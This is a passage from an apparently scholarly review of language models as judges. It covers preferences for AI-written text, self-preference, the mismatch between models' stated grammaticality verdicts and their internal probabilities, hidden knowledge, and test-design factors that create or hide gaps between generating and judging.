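Models look less deficient when all the jokes are reasonably good, partly because people then disagree so much. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people all agreed on only 31.7% of 60 pairs of jokes, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked at random. A model judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of the pairs. The paper calls this well above chance, but random guessing would do at least that well on 60 pairs about one time in eight. *HumorRank* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B's agreement with two people did not differ significantly from human agreement, but with only 90 pairs, the test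 could have missed a real difference.

Agreement among models does not show that they agree with people. *Cards Against LLMs* (2026) tested five models on a humour game and found that they agreed with each other substantially more than with human players. Shared preferences for certain positions in the list of options and for certain kinds of content explained much of the agreement among the models. Si and colleagues had similarly warned that a model judging research ideas may be more consistent than human reviewers because it relies on misleading cues.

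### A preference for AI style

Some of these poor judgments may come from a preference for AI-written text rather than an inability to tell good writing from bad. In one example, a model compared a restaurant scene by the Nobel-winning writer Annie Ernaux with its own version, in which the narrator explains that this was "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The model preferred its own version and praised its emotional depth.

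That example comes from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, in which Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) combined five sets of paired texts into a benchmark of writing quality. The judge has to pick the better text of each pair, so guessing scores 50%. One set pairs human text with AI text, and another pairs passages by award-winning authors with imitations by writing students. The results below include two reasoning models from OpenAI, o1 and o3, and a small model that the researchers trained on experts' edits of AI drafts:

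| Judge | Human text against AI text | Two human texts | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 47.7% | 40.9% |
| o1 | 25.8% | 68.7% | 51.7% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 67.5% | 64.3% |
| Small trained judge | 99.8% | 67.3% | 74.3% |

o1 scored near chance overall. It did as well as the trained judge when both texts were by people, but far worse than chance when one was by a model. A preference for AI text therefore explains much of its low score, unless o1 recognised the published passages by famous authors. GPT-4o was near chance even on the human pairs, so the same preference doesn't fully explain its results. The newer o3 mostly chose the human text, so not all language models have this preference.

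The first column measures something narrower than literary judgment, since a program that only detects AI text, without assessing quality, scored 100% on it. The paper also rates model writing well below that of professional authors, but it uses the trained judge's scores rather than human ratings. The results suggest that GPT-4o is weak at both writing and judging writing.

Models can also overrate AI text without preferring their own. In the oogiri study, GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude overrated AI jokes in general, but each gave Gemini's jokes the highest average rating among the three models, followed by GPT-4.1's and then Claude's. Human raters put them in the same order.

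Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies overstated self-preference because models often judge at random when a question is hard for them. They looked at cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, then replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model:

Excess self-preference = (chance of choosing its own poor answer) − (chance of choosing the other model's poor answer)

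On one set of user instructions, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own poor answer 39.1% of the time, but its excess was only 6.8 points. For Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, the figures were 43.5% and 22.9 points. In reproductions of four earlier studies, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence against much of the reported self-preference, but it doesn't rule out a general preference for AI style, which would largely cancel out because the replacement answers also came from models.

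Models may rate AI text highly because it is predictable to them. Tutone and colleagues found that their judge tended to give lower originality ratings to stories that were harder for it to predict, the opposite of what one would expect. Human ratings also fell slightly as stories became less predictable, so incoherent writing may partly explain the pattern.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested whether the training that makes a model's stories more predictable also makes it prefer predictable stories. The study followed two families of small open models from their initial versions through later training. Their stories became 7% to 25% less surprising, as measured by a model from the other family. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, the best estimates indicate that no trained model's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as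 one percentage point. An increase of up to about five points remains possible for the pairs that differed most.

The wording of the question mattered much more. To check that the models could judge at all, Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies whose words they had shuffled. Every model could pick the real story when asked which was "better", but all the trained models failed the check when asked which was "more creative", and one chose the shuffled copy 87% of the time.

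## Stated judgments and internal probabilities

The judges described so far mostly answered a question in words. But a language model also gives every possible text a probability, so researchers can compare its internal probabilities for two texts without asking it anything. If the right text has the higher probability but the model's stated judgment is wrong, the model may have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it when asked. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with grammar, because models write grammatically and the right answer is usually clear.

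### Two ways to test a model's grammar

Researchers can test a language model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. They can ask it whether "Every child have studied" is a good English sentence, or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to that sentence and to "Every child has studied". These two sentences are a minimal pair, meaning that they differ only in the feature being tested.

A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. These products are tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

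log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + …

Here is the calculation with invented natural logarithms, treating each word as one token:

| Token | "Every child has studied" | "Every child have studied" |
|---|---|---|
| Every | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| child | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| has / have | −2.5 | −6.5 |
| studied | −7.5 | −7.0 |
| Total | −20.0 | −23.5 |

The grammatical sentence's natural log probability is higher by 3.5, so the model is about 33 times (e to the power 3.5) as likely to write it as the ungrammatical one. A model could pass this test even if the word "grammatical" never appeared in its training data.

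The totals are of little use for comparing sentences outside the pair. Every extra word adds a negative number, so "Every child in the village has studied" might total −30.5, far below the total for the ungrammatical "Every child have studied". Dividing by the number of words would correct this case, but it wouldn't help with rare words. If the rare word "axolotl" scores −14 where "child" scored −4, the grammatical "Every axolotl has studied" totals −30, or −7.5 per word, which is still below the ungrammatical sentence's −5.9 per word.

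Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, express this idea formally. The probability of a sentence s depends on how likely people are to express its message m, and on whether they do so grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all m and g

Suppose people make a grammatical error with a small probability ε, and there are K equally likely errors. If a sentence and a version with one error express the same message, the probability of the message, P(m), cancels out of the ratio of the two sentences' probabilities, which is then about K/ε. If one sentence in 100 has an error and there are ten possible errors, the grammatical version is about 1,000 times as probable, however rare the message. For unrelated sentences, P(m) doesn't cancel, and it can easily differ by a factor of more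 than 1,000.

Changing even one word can alter a sentence's meaning, which can also affect its probability. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon. Researchers used 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese to confirm that probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences aren't paired.

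### Verdicts that were worse than probabilities

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, made the case that a model's verdicts can understate what it has learned about language. They tested three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series on four tasks:

| Task | Example | Items |
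|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large …" | 606 |
| Choose the likelier word | "The archer released the arrow / interview" | 395 |
| Judge each sentence separately | "Every child has / have studied" | 735 pairs |
| Choose the better sentence | The same pairs, shown together | 735 pairs |

For each task, they compared the direct probabilities with three kinds of prompt. They checked which answer to the prompt, such as "Yes" or "No", the model assigned a higher probability, rather than sampling a written reply. Both methods therefore read probabilities, but only prompting required the model to respond to a question about language.

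The direct method nearly always matched or beat the prompts. In the third task the comparison was uneven, because the direct method only had to rank the two sentences, while the prompts needed a correct yes or no for each. A model that answered "Yes" to both would score 50%, even if it gave "Yes" a higher probability for the correct sentence. When the prompt showed both sentences together, accuracy rose for every model that performed above chance, but the direct method was still generally more accurate.

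A small experiment in Mandarin gave the opposite result. GPT-3.5 assigned the higher probability to the right sentence in about 60% of pairs, but answered prompts correctly about 80% of the time. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimised for English may have needed the extra Chinese text in the prompt.

The two methods also agreed less on how strongly the model preferred one option as the task moved from predicting a word to comparing sentences, and as the prompt became less like plain next-word prediction. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If a prompt quotes the same words and asks what comes next, the answer should still be "are", but the model is now predicting what follows a question, so the probabilities may differ.

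A sentence's probability is the chance that the model will write it, so these results are a kind of reversed gap. The models were better at assigning higher probability to grammatical sentences than at identifying them when asked. But a wrong judgment doesn't prove that the model hasn't learned the grammatical rule.

### The dispute over grammaticality judgments

Just after Hu and Levy's paper, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) reported in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* that the models judged grammaticality barely better than chance. They asked ChatGPT and two earlier OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, whether each of 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, was grammatically correct. They asked each model every question ten times, for 2,400 answers in total.

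The models were right 57.2% of the time and answered yes 74.7% of the time. Davinci-003's overall figures imply that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences but rejected only about one in six of the ungrammatical ones. When the researchers repeated a question, the models changed their previous answer roughly a fifth of the time. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a basic part of human language ability, telling possible sentences from impossible ones.

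Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied by pairing each sentence with a version that differed only in the relevant feature. davinci-002 and davinci-003 assigned the correct sentence a higher probability almost every time. The exception was sentences with several nested clauses, on which people also scored below chance, at 47.1%. The models' probabilities also predicted which sentences people would accept, with correlations of about 0.7 in absolute value.

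The models then received the exact prompt that people had seen, which asked for C if a sentence was correct and N if it wasn't. The two davinci models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people. The davinci models therefore show a clear mismatch between probabilities and verdicts, while GPT-4's score shows that a model's verdicts needn't be this poor.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that people had judged single sentences, while the probability test compared pairs. They argued that if probability reveals grammaticality, some cut-off should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best cut-off classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci-002 and 58% for davinci-003, about the same accuracy as the models' stated judgments. They also found that Hu et al. had counted "I will be meeting with John and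 Karen C" as a correct answer because it ended in C. They quote only this one reply, so it's unclear how much such scoring affected the results.

Failing the cut-off test is weak evidence against the models, because length, rare words and unusual messages would make a model fail even if it had learned every rule. But the objection about minimal pairs is fair, because success on them shows only that a rule affects what a model writes, not that the model can judge a sentence in isolation.

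The critics' follow-up, *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2025), narrowed the disagreement. It tested four of the original eight grammatical features, chosen because earlier models had done poorly on them. ChatGPT-4 judged 80% of the sentences correctly, compared with 76% for people. Its lead came entirely from grammatical sentences, of which it accepted 93.5%. It also changed its answers slightly more often than people did. The researchers had already published the test sentences, so its training data may have included them.

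Probabilities can also mislead when sentences are carefully matched. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found conditions in which every model they tested did worse than chance at telling unlikely events from impossible ones. The models gave a higher probability to a car receiving a parking ticket "by the brake" than "by the explorer", apparently because brakes are more related to cars. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, compared the effect of grammatical errors on eight models' probabilities with the effects of rare wording and odd meanings. They concluded that differences in probability alone can't establish what a model has learned about grammar.

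### Whether a model consults its own probabilities

A model asked to judge a sentence could in principle base its verdict on the probability it assigns to that sentence. Song, Mahowald and Hu (*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, 2025) looked for signs of this in 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Agreement between a model's verdicts and its probabilities isn't enough, because two accurate methods will agree whenever both are right. Song and colleagues therefore checked whether a model's verdicts matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model. Some of their models were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. For each pair of sentences S₁ and S₂, they calculated the direct preference as

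Direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

and compared it with how strongly the model favoured S₁ when a prompt asked about the sentences.

Both methods were accurate on the full set of 1,048 minimal pairs, but they agreed only weakly (kappa of about 0.25). On the 294 pairs with enough disagreement to be informative, the correlation between the two preferences never exceeded 0.25. A model's verdicts predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word, gave the same result.

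This is good evidence that these models' verdicts aren't simply reports of their probabilities, but it doesn't rule out that training could create such a link. *Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour were better at it than other models trained on the same facts, although they failed when the behaviour involved longer responses. Song and colleagues point out that this study didn't fully control for how similar the models were.

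They also found that models below 70 billion parameters did better when judged by their probabilities, as in Hu and Levy's study, but larger ones did better when prompted. They suggest that larger models handle the extra demands of answering a question better. In grammar, probabilities may therefore outperform stated judgments mostly in small or old models.

### Comparing the two across many answers

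Li and colleagues measured generator–validator consistency using answers that a model actually writes. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to answers that a model would rarely write. Gemma 2 2B answered yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". It answered no when asked whether olives are fruit, even though "fruit" was its most probable next word after "Olives are a kind of".

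Rodriguez and colleagues give each answer two scores. If p is the probability of the answer's first token when the model is completing the sentence, then

Generator log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

Validator log-odds = log(P(yes) / P(no))

If the model generates an answer with a probability of 2%, the generator log-odds are about −3.9. If it gives "yes" a 90% probability and "no" 10%, the validator log-odds are about 2.2. The gap is small if answers with higher generator log-odds also tend to have higher validator log-odds, even if the two values differ. The researchers measure this with a correlation across all questions and answers.

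By this measure, a model can have a gap without making any mistakes. "Dog", "mammal" and "animal" are all correct for a poodle, so a good judge should accept all three, even though a good writer would use "dog" far more often. The correlation also doesn't show whether the model is better at generating or judging, so it can't test the own-score claim.

To reduce the gap, Rodriguez and colleagues trained the validator to rank answers in the same order as the generator. They took two question–answer pairs, w and l, where the generator had given w the higher probability, and minimised

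Loss = −log σ(β × [log P(yes | w) − log P(yes | l)])

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The loss is small when the model is more inclined to answer yes about w than about l. They also tried the reverse, fitting the generator to the validator. These are some of the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| | Before training | Validator fitted to generator | Generator fitted to validator |
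|---|---|---|---|
| Categories: correlation | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Categories: generator score | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Categories: validator score | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Trivia: correlation | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Trivia: generator score | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Trivia: right answers accepted | 64% | 40% | 99.9% |

The generator score is the average of 1/rank across the right answers, so it would be 1 if every right answer ranked first. The validator score for categories is the chance that the model ranks a true statement above a false one. The trivia test had only right answers, so the model may have accepted 99.9% of them only because it accepts almost any answer.

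Fitting the validator to the generator raised the correlation by 0.318 on average. Rodriguez and colleagues describe this as closing the gap by 31.8%, but the figure is the increase in correlation, not a share of the original gap. Fitting the generator to the validator raised the correlation less, and on a test of synonyms the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.47. The researchers suggest that the generator's probabilities are more reliable because they come from the original training on text, while the ability to respond to questions about an answer comes more from later training.

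The table gives reason to doubt that the generator is the better guide. On categories, fitting the generator to the validator more than doubled the generator's score, while fitting the validator to the generator made the validator slightly worse. On trivia, the method with the higher correlation made Gemma worse at both answering and accepting right answers. The Llama models lost little accuracy when answering, so this doesn't always happen, but a smaller gap by this measure doesn't guarantee a better model.

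### Facts that models encode but don't write

For obscure facts, a model's probabilities can be a worse guide than its verdicts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or manufactured a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the right answer if it was missing, and scored every candidate in several ways. For each question, they defined knowledge as

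K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

One score was the probability of writing the answer. Another was the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. For a third, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict correctness from the numbers inside the model as it processed each answer. These are Gemma 2 9B's scores for the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine:

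| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma usually answered "BMW" and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the two right answers above all the others. But all the probe's scores were below 0.5, so using 0.5 as the cutoff for a correct answer would have rejected every candidate.

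The probe had a higher average K than either kind of probability for all three models and all four types of fact. Its advantage over the best of the other scores averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. The probe was trained on about 2,000 other questions with known answers, so its success shows that the model contains the information, but not that the model can use it unaided.

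The verdicts need no such training and were consistently better than the probability of writing the answer. This is the opposite of Hu and Levy's result, and the models were well below the 70 billion parameters at which Song and colleagues saw verdicts do better than probabilities. A likely reason is that the candidates weren't minimal pairs. "BMW" is a common answer to questions about manufacturers and "Volvo Buses" is a rare one, so their probabilities reflect much more than whether they are correct.

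### Likelihoods against written answers

The same problem arises when researchers score multiple-choice tests by likelihood. They append each option to the question and count the most probable one as the model's choice. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, compared this method with letting models write their answers, using 36 open models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. These are the average scores on four tests:

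| Test | Likelihood | Written, answer only | Written, reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39.9% | 59.4% | 62.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 46.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 33.2% | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| GPQA | 25.9% | 32.3% | 31.8% |

The models did much better when they wrote their answers than when the options were scored by likelihood. Most of this advantage remained when the prompt asked for only the answer, so written reasoning can't be the main explanation. Other possible explanations are that the options differ in length and wording, which affects their likelihood, and that the models had all been trained to follow instructions, which likelihood scoring makes little use of.

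A study could therefore find a large reversed gap only because it measured choosing by the likelihoods a model assigns and generating by the answers it writes. West and colleagues avoided this problem because their models wrote both their choices and their answers.

### Which reversed gaps this explains

The difference between a model's stated judgments and its internal probabilities best explains results like those from the davinci models, whose probabilities followed grammatical rules that their judgments didn't. It might also explain why ChatGPT could add 7 and 8 but then reject 15 as the answer. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this at the time, because the company didn't share token probabilities for its chat models.

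It explains much less when a model's probabilities also favour the wrong answer, as they often do when the model chooses among its own answers. In the hidden-knowledge study, the most probable of 1,000 answers was right 22.3% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer.

The comparison with humans is also largely unaffected. People also have to turn what they know into a judgment, and in West and colleagues' experiments their judgments were usually more accurate than GPT-4's. If GPT-4's internal probabilities had favoured the right options, that would help explain why it did worse, but its choices would still have been wrong.

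## What a fair comparison of generating and judging requires

The choice between reading a model's verdicts and reading its probabilities can create or hide a reversed gap. A model's judging score also depends on how many answers it sees at once, how much it may write before its verdict, and which questions count.

### The format of the test

A judge's raw score depends both on how well it can tell right answers from wrong ones and on how readily it calls an answer right. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose that the judge's impression of how correct each answer is can be written as a number. For wrong answers, these numbers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For right answers, the same curve is shifted up by d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is the judge's sensitivity. A judge with a d′ of 0 can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

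In a yes-or-no test, the judge accepts any answer whose number is above a cut-off. An unbiased judge puts the cut-off halfway between the two means, at d′/2, so it accepts right answers as often as it rejects wrong ones. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then for a d′ of 1

Yes-or-no accuracy = Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.5) = 69%

If the judge sees one right and one wrong answer together, it picks the one with the higher number. The difference between the two numbers has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances add. The judge is correct whenever this difference is above zero:

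Two-option accuracy = Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.71) = 76%

With four options, the right answer's number has to beat three others, which happens about 55% of the time. The correction for guessing that Mancoridis and Hitzig used doesn't make these scores agree:

| Test taken by the same judge (d′ = 1) | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, unbiased | 69% | 0.38 |
| Two options | 76% | 0.52 |
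| Four options | 55% | 0.40 |

If this judge also wrote right answers 65% of the time, it would have a reversed gap on the four-option test but not on the other two.

Yes-or-no scores fall further when the judge is biased. *Two choices good, four choices better*, a study of depth perception in children, explains that a forced choice between options avoids this because the judge has no cut-off to set. The effect can be large. When GPT-4.1 marked olympiad solutions for Pandit and colleagues, it accepted 98% of right steps and 86% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 56%. Its sensitivity is

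d′ = z(0.98) − z(0.86) = 2.05 − 1.08 = 0.97

where z is the inverse of Φ. With an unbiased cut-off, a judge this sensitive would score about 69%, so much of GPT-4.1's poor result came from leniency. Balanced accuracy doesn't correct for a badly placed cut-off.

These formulas assume that the numbers representing a model's impression of correctness vary equally for right and wrong answers. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this on 168,000 answers to factual questions from three small open models, using the probability a model gave its own answer as the impression of correctness. The numbers varied more for right answers than for wrong ones in all 42 conditions, so the calculation for GPT-4.1 is only approximate.

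Converting scores to d′ also doesn't correct for how tempting the wrong answers are. In Cacioli's study, Llama 3 8B picked the right option from four 97.5% of the time, a d′ of 3.3. But its probabilities separated its own right and wrong answers by only 1.4 on a version of the same measure. Cacioli points to the difficulty of measuring d′ when scores are near 100%. Another likely reason for the gap is that the wrong options in the multiple-choice test were matched to the right one by topic and length, while the wrong answers in the other test were mistakes the model had actually made.

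### Steps that a test adds

Months before infants can say an object's name, they look towards the object when they hear it named, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether these demands hold back small language models more than large ones.

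The study tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and no instruction training. In one comparison, the models either wrote an answer, which was the high-demand version, or chose one, meaning that the researchers checked which of several fixed answers had the highest probability. The tasks were number patterns and puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, not $3. In the other comparison, the models either answered a question about language or assigned probabilities directly. The tasks were predicting the last word of a passage and picking the grammatical sentence of a pair.

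For every task except word prediction, which they scored by log probability, they measured the cost of the extra demands as

Demand gap = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

where p₁ is accuracy on the low-demand version and p₂ is accuracy on the high-demand one. The gap tended to be smaller for larger models on all four tasks, and the trend was statistically significant on all but the puzzles. In the Pythia family, however, it stayed roughly flat on most tasks. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training, and on both tasks they tried, the low-demand version revealed its abilities earlier.

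An added step could lower small models' scores more than large models' scores. Suppose a small model can answer 60% of the questions but performs the extra step correctly only half the time, while a large one can answer 90% and performs the step correctly 95% of the time. The small model's score falls by 30 points, to 30%, and the large one's falls by fewer than 5, to about 86%. Hu and Frank suggest that larger models may be better at interpreting a question about language, or at keeping track of a result while processing other text, but they didn't test either explanation.

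Guessing could produce part of the pattern seen when comparing writing with choosing. With two options, a model that knows 10% of the answers and guesses the rest chooses correctly 55% of the time, a demand gap of 2.4. A model that knows 80% chooses correctly 90% of the time, a gap of 0.8. The gap shrinks even though neither model had trouble with any extra step. The two language tasks are better evidence because guessing gives 50% in both versions of the grammar test, and the word-prediction test has no options to guess from. The grammar result was only just significant (p = 0.046), but the word-prediction result was stronger (p = 0.005).

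A low-demand test can also make a model look more capable than it is. On the puzzles, the small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but gave much more probability to other, odd answers. They would pass a test of choosing between the two without being able to solve the puzzle.

Writing was harder than choosing in these experiments, but West and colleagues found the opposite. Hu and Frank suggest that the hard negatives in West and colleagues' tests may explain the difference. West and colleagues also had models write down their choice, which adds demands that comparing probabilities avoids.

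A judging test with long instructions and a fixed reply format will therefore tend to exaggerate a reversed gap in small models. Llama 2 7B, for example, failed to name any option in a quarter of its replies. A small model may also misunderstand the task. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) traced the weakest model's poor score on a memory test to misunderstanding the task rather than to a limited memory.

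### Choices that exaggerate a reversed gap

A written solution to a mathematics problem usually includes its working, while a one-word verdict has none. Comparing the two pits a model that has reasoned against one that hasn't. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, measured how much this matters by running the same small Qwen3 models with and without reasoning before the verdict. The models picked the better of two responses from RewardBench, a test for AI judges, and saw each pair in both orders:

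| Category | 0.6B, no reasoning | 0.6B, reasoning | 4B, no reasoning | 4B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% | 83.0% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 44.5% | 46.6% | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% | 48.1% | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning problems | 51.5% | 70.3% | 77.1% | 96.1% |

On reasoning problems, the 4-billion-parameter model's rise from 77.1% to 96.1% corresponds to an increase in d′ from about 1.0 to 2.5. A study that let the model reason when writing but not when judging could therefore find a large reversed gap caused only by the difference in instructions.

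The benefit of reasoning before judging depends on the subject. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared judging with and without reasoning on three benchmarks, using Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and code. It helped little with safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes made those judgments worse. In some of the failures, reasoning led the model to consider something irrelevant. Oh and colleagues asked for verdicts on trivia without any reasoning, and these results suggest that letting the models reason first might not have changed their scores much.

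The effect of explaining a verdict first also depends on the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured the consistency of judges' verdicts, not their accuracy. On difficult comparisons, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent when they couldn't write an explanation before giving a verdict, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed about as consistent or improved slightly.

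Lu and colleagues avoided the imbalance by telling models to reason step by step both when solving and when marking. Even with the same instructions, though, a model may write 2,000 tokens to solve a problem and 200 to check the answer. Researchers can set the same token limit for both tasks and report how many tokens the model used on each. Allowing more tokens for judging than for generating can hide a reversed gap, in which the model generates better than it judges.

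Choosing wrong options because they fool models also lowers the judging score without changing the generating score. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the related practice of using a model to find and remove a dataset's easy questions. On MNLI, where models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most of their 18 models scored between 80% and 90%. After they filtered the dataset with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%.

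Filtering made the questions harder, especially for models built from the same base as the filter, so the selection partly reflected the filter's own weaknesses. The filter also kept a disproportionate share of questions on which human annotators disagreed, some of which may have no clear answer. HellaSwag, one of the datasets West and colleagues used, was filtered in a similar way, but with models much older than GPT-4, so the effect on GPT-4 was probably smaller.

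A gap can also appear when researchers count only the questions that a model first answered correctly. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and judges 80% correctly, with no link between the two. On the questions it answered correctly, its generating score is 100% by definition, but its judging score is still 80%. The selection alone creates a 20-point gap in favor of generating, and keeping only the questions the model judged correctly would produce the opposite gap.

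This kind of selection is a legitimate way to show that a model failed to use something it apparently knew. Mancoridis and colleagues used it for this purpose when they counted only correctly defined concepts. But some of the selected answers will have been lucky, so in a fair comparison the model must answer again as well as judge. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) reduces the role of luck differently. Before testing how a simultaneous arithmetic task affects comprehension, it excludes every sentence type on which a model scored below 80%, so a single lucky answer makes little difference.

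### Choices that conceal one

Grading errors usually affect generating scores more than judging scores, because a free-form answer is harder to mark than a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had models end their replies with "Final answer:" and compared a simple matching program's marks with those of a much more reliable AI grader. The program underrated Qwen3 32B by 23.8 points on multiple-choice tests. It underrated Llama 3 70B by 30.4 points on mathematics, almost entirely because it couldn't find the answer in the reply. Errors of this size could hide a 20-point lead for generating over judging.

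Researchers can correct for this if they have people check a sample of the grader's decisions, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does for AI graders. If a is the share of right answers that the grader accepts and r is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, then

True accuracy = (reported accuracy + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

A human spot-check found that Cacioli's automatic grader had marked about 30% of correct answers wrong, mostly because they were wordy or used a name missing from the answer key. If such a grader also accepted 1% of wrong answers, it would give a score of about 49% to a model that was right 70% of the time. Putting that score (0.49), the share of correct answers accepted (0.70) and the share of wrong answers rejected (0.99) into the formula recovers the 70%. A grader that is too lenient raises the score instead, which exaggerates the gap between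 generating and judging.

Exposure to test questions in training can hide or exaggerate a reversed gap, although Hu and Frank, like West and colleagues, don't expect it to favour one method over the other. It hides the gap if a model has memorised the wording of the right option, and exaggerates it if the model can reproduce a memorised solution but still misses a subtle error in an unfamiliar one. New questions avoid both problems.

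### Which people, and how they are scored

In tests of the human-comparison claim, inattentive human judges hide a reversed gap by making the model's judgments look better by comparison. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers paid almost £800 for crowdworkers to check summaries. They screened the workers, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check designed to be easy. Only 24% of the workers passed, while the language models Gemma 3 and o3-mini both did. Careless human writing has the opposite effect, because it makes the model appear to match people at generating. The short reference answers in West and colleagues' experiments may have had this effect.

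Even with careful participants, "human performance" can mean several different numbers. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, had 73 students and crowdworkers decide whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to several people, to one specific person or to nobody in particular. More than 40 set-ups of language models did the same. The results on 174 comments were:

| Who labelled the comments | Accuracy |
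|---|---|
| Best person | 95.7% |
| Best model, Kimi K3 | 94.5% |
| Majority vote of the people | 86.2% |
| Average of the better half of the people | 78.5% |

Kimi K3 scored slightly below the best person but 16 points above the average of the better half of the people. But it was the best of more than 40 set-ups, and each person labelled only 48 comments, so both top scores probably include some luck. Hartmann tested only labelling, so the study doesn't show whether the model judges worse than it writes.

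Taking the best human answer to each question sets a much higher standard. *SEER* (2025) had three crowdworkers mark the words in a text that express an emotion. Many models beat the average worker, but when only the best worker's answer for each text counted, just one model beat the human score, slightly and on one of two tasks. That comparison is unfair to the models, because picking the best worker for each text requires the answer key. If three people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, but at least one of them is right 97% of the time.

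A model can also beat people because the answer key is poor. *HUME* (2025) compared people with 13 models that represent texts as numbers, on tasks such as rating how similar two sentences are. People ranked fourth overall. But models often performed outside the human range on datasets where the annotators disagreed, and the paper suggests these models may have learned quirks of the data.

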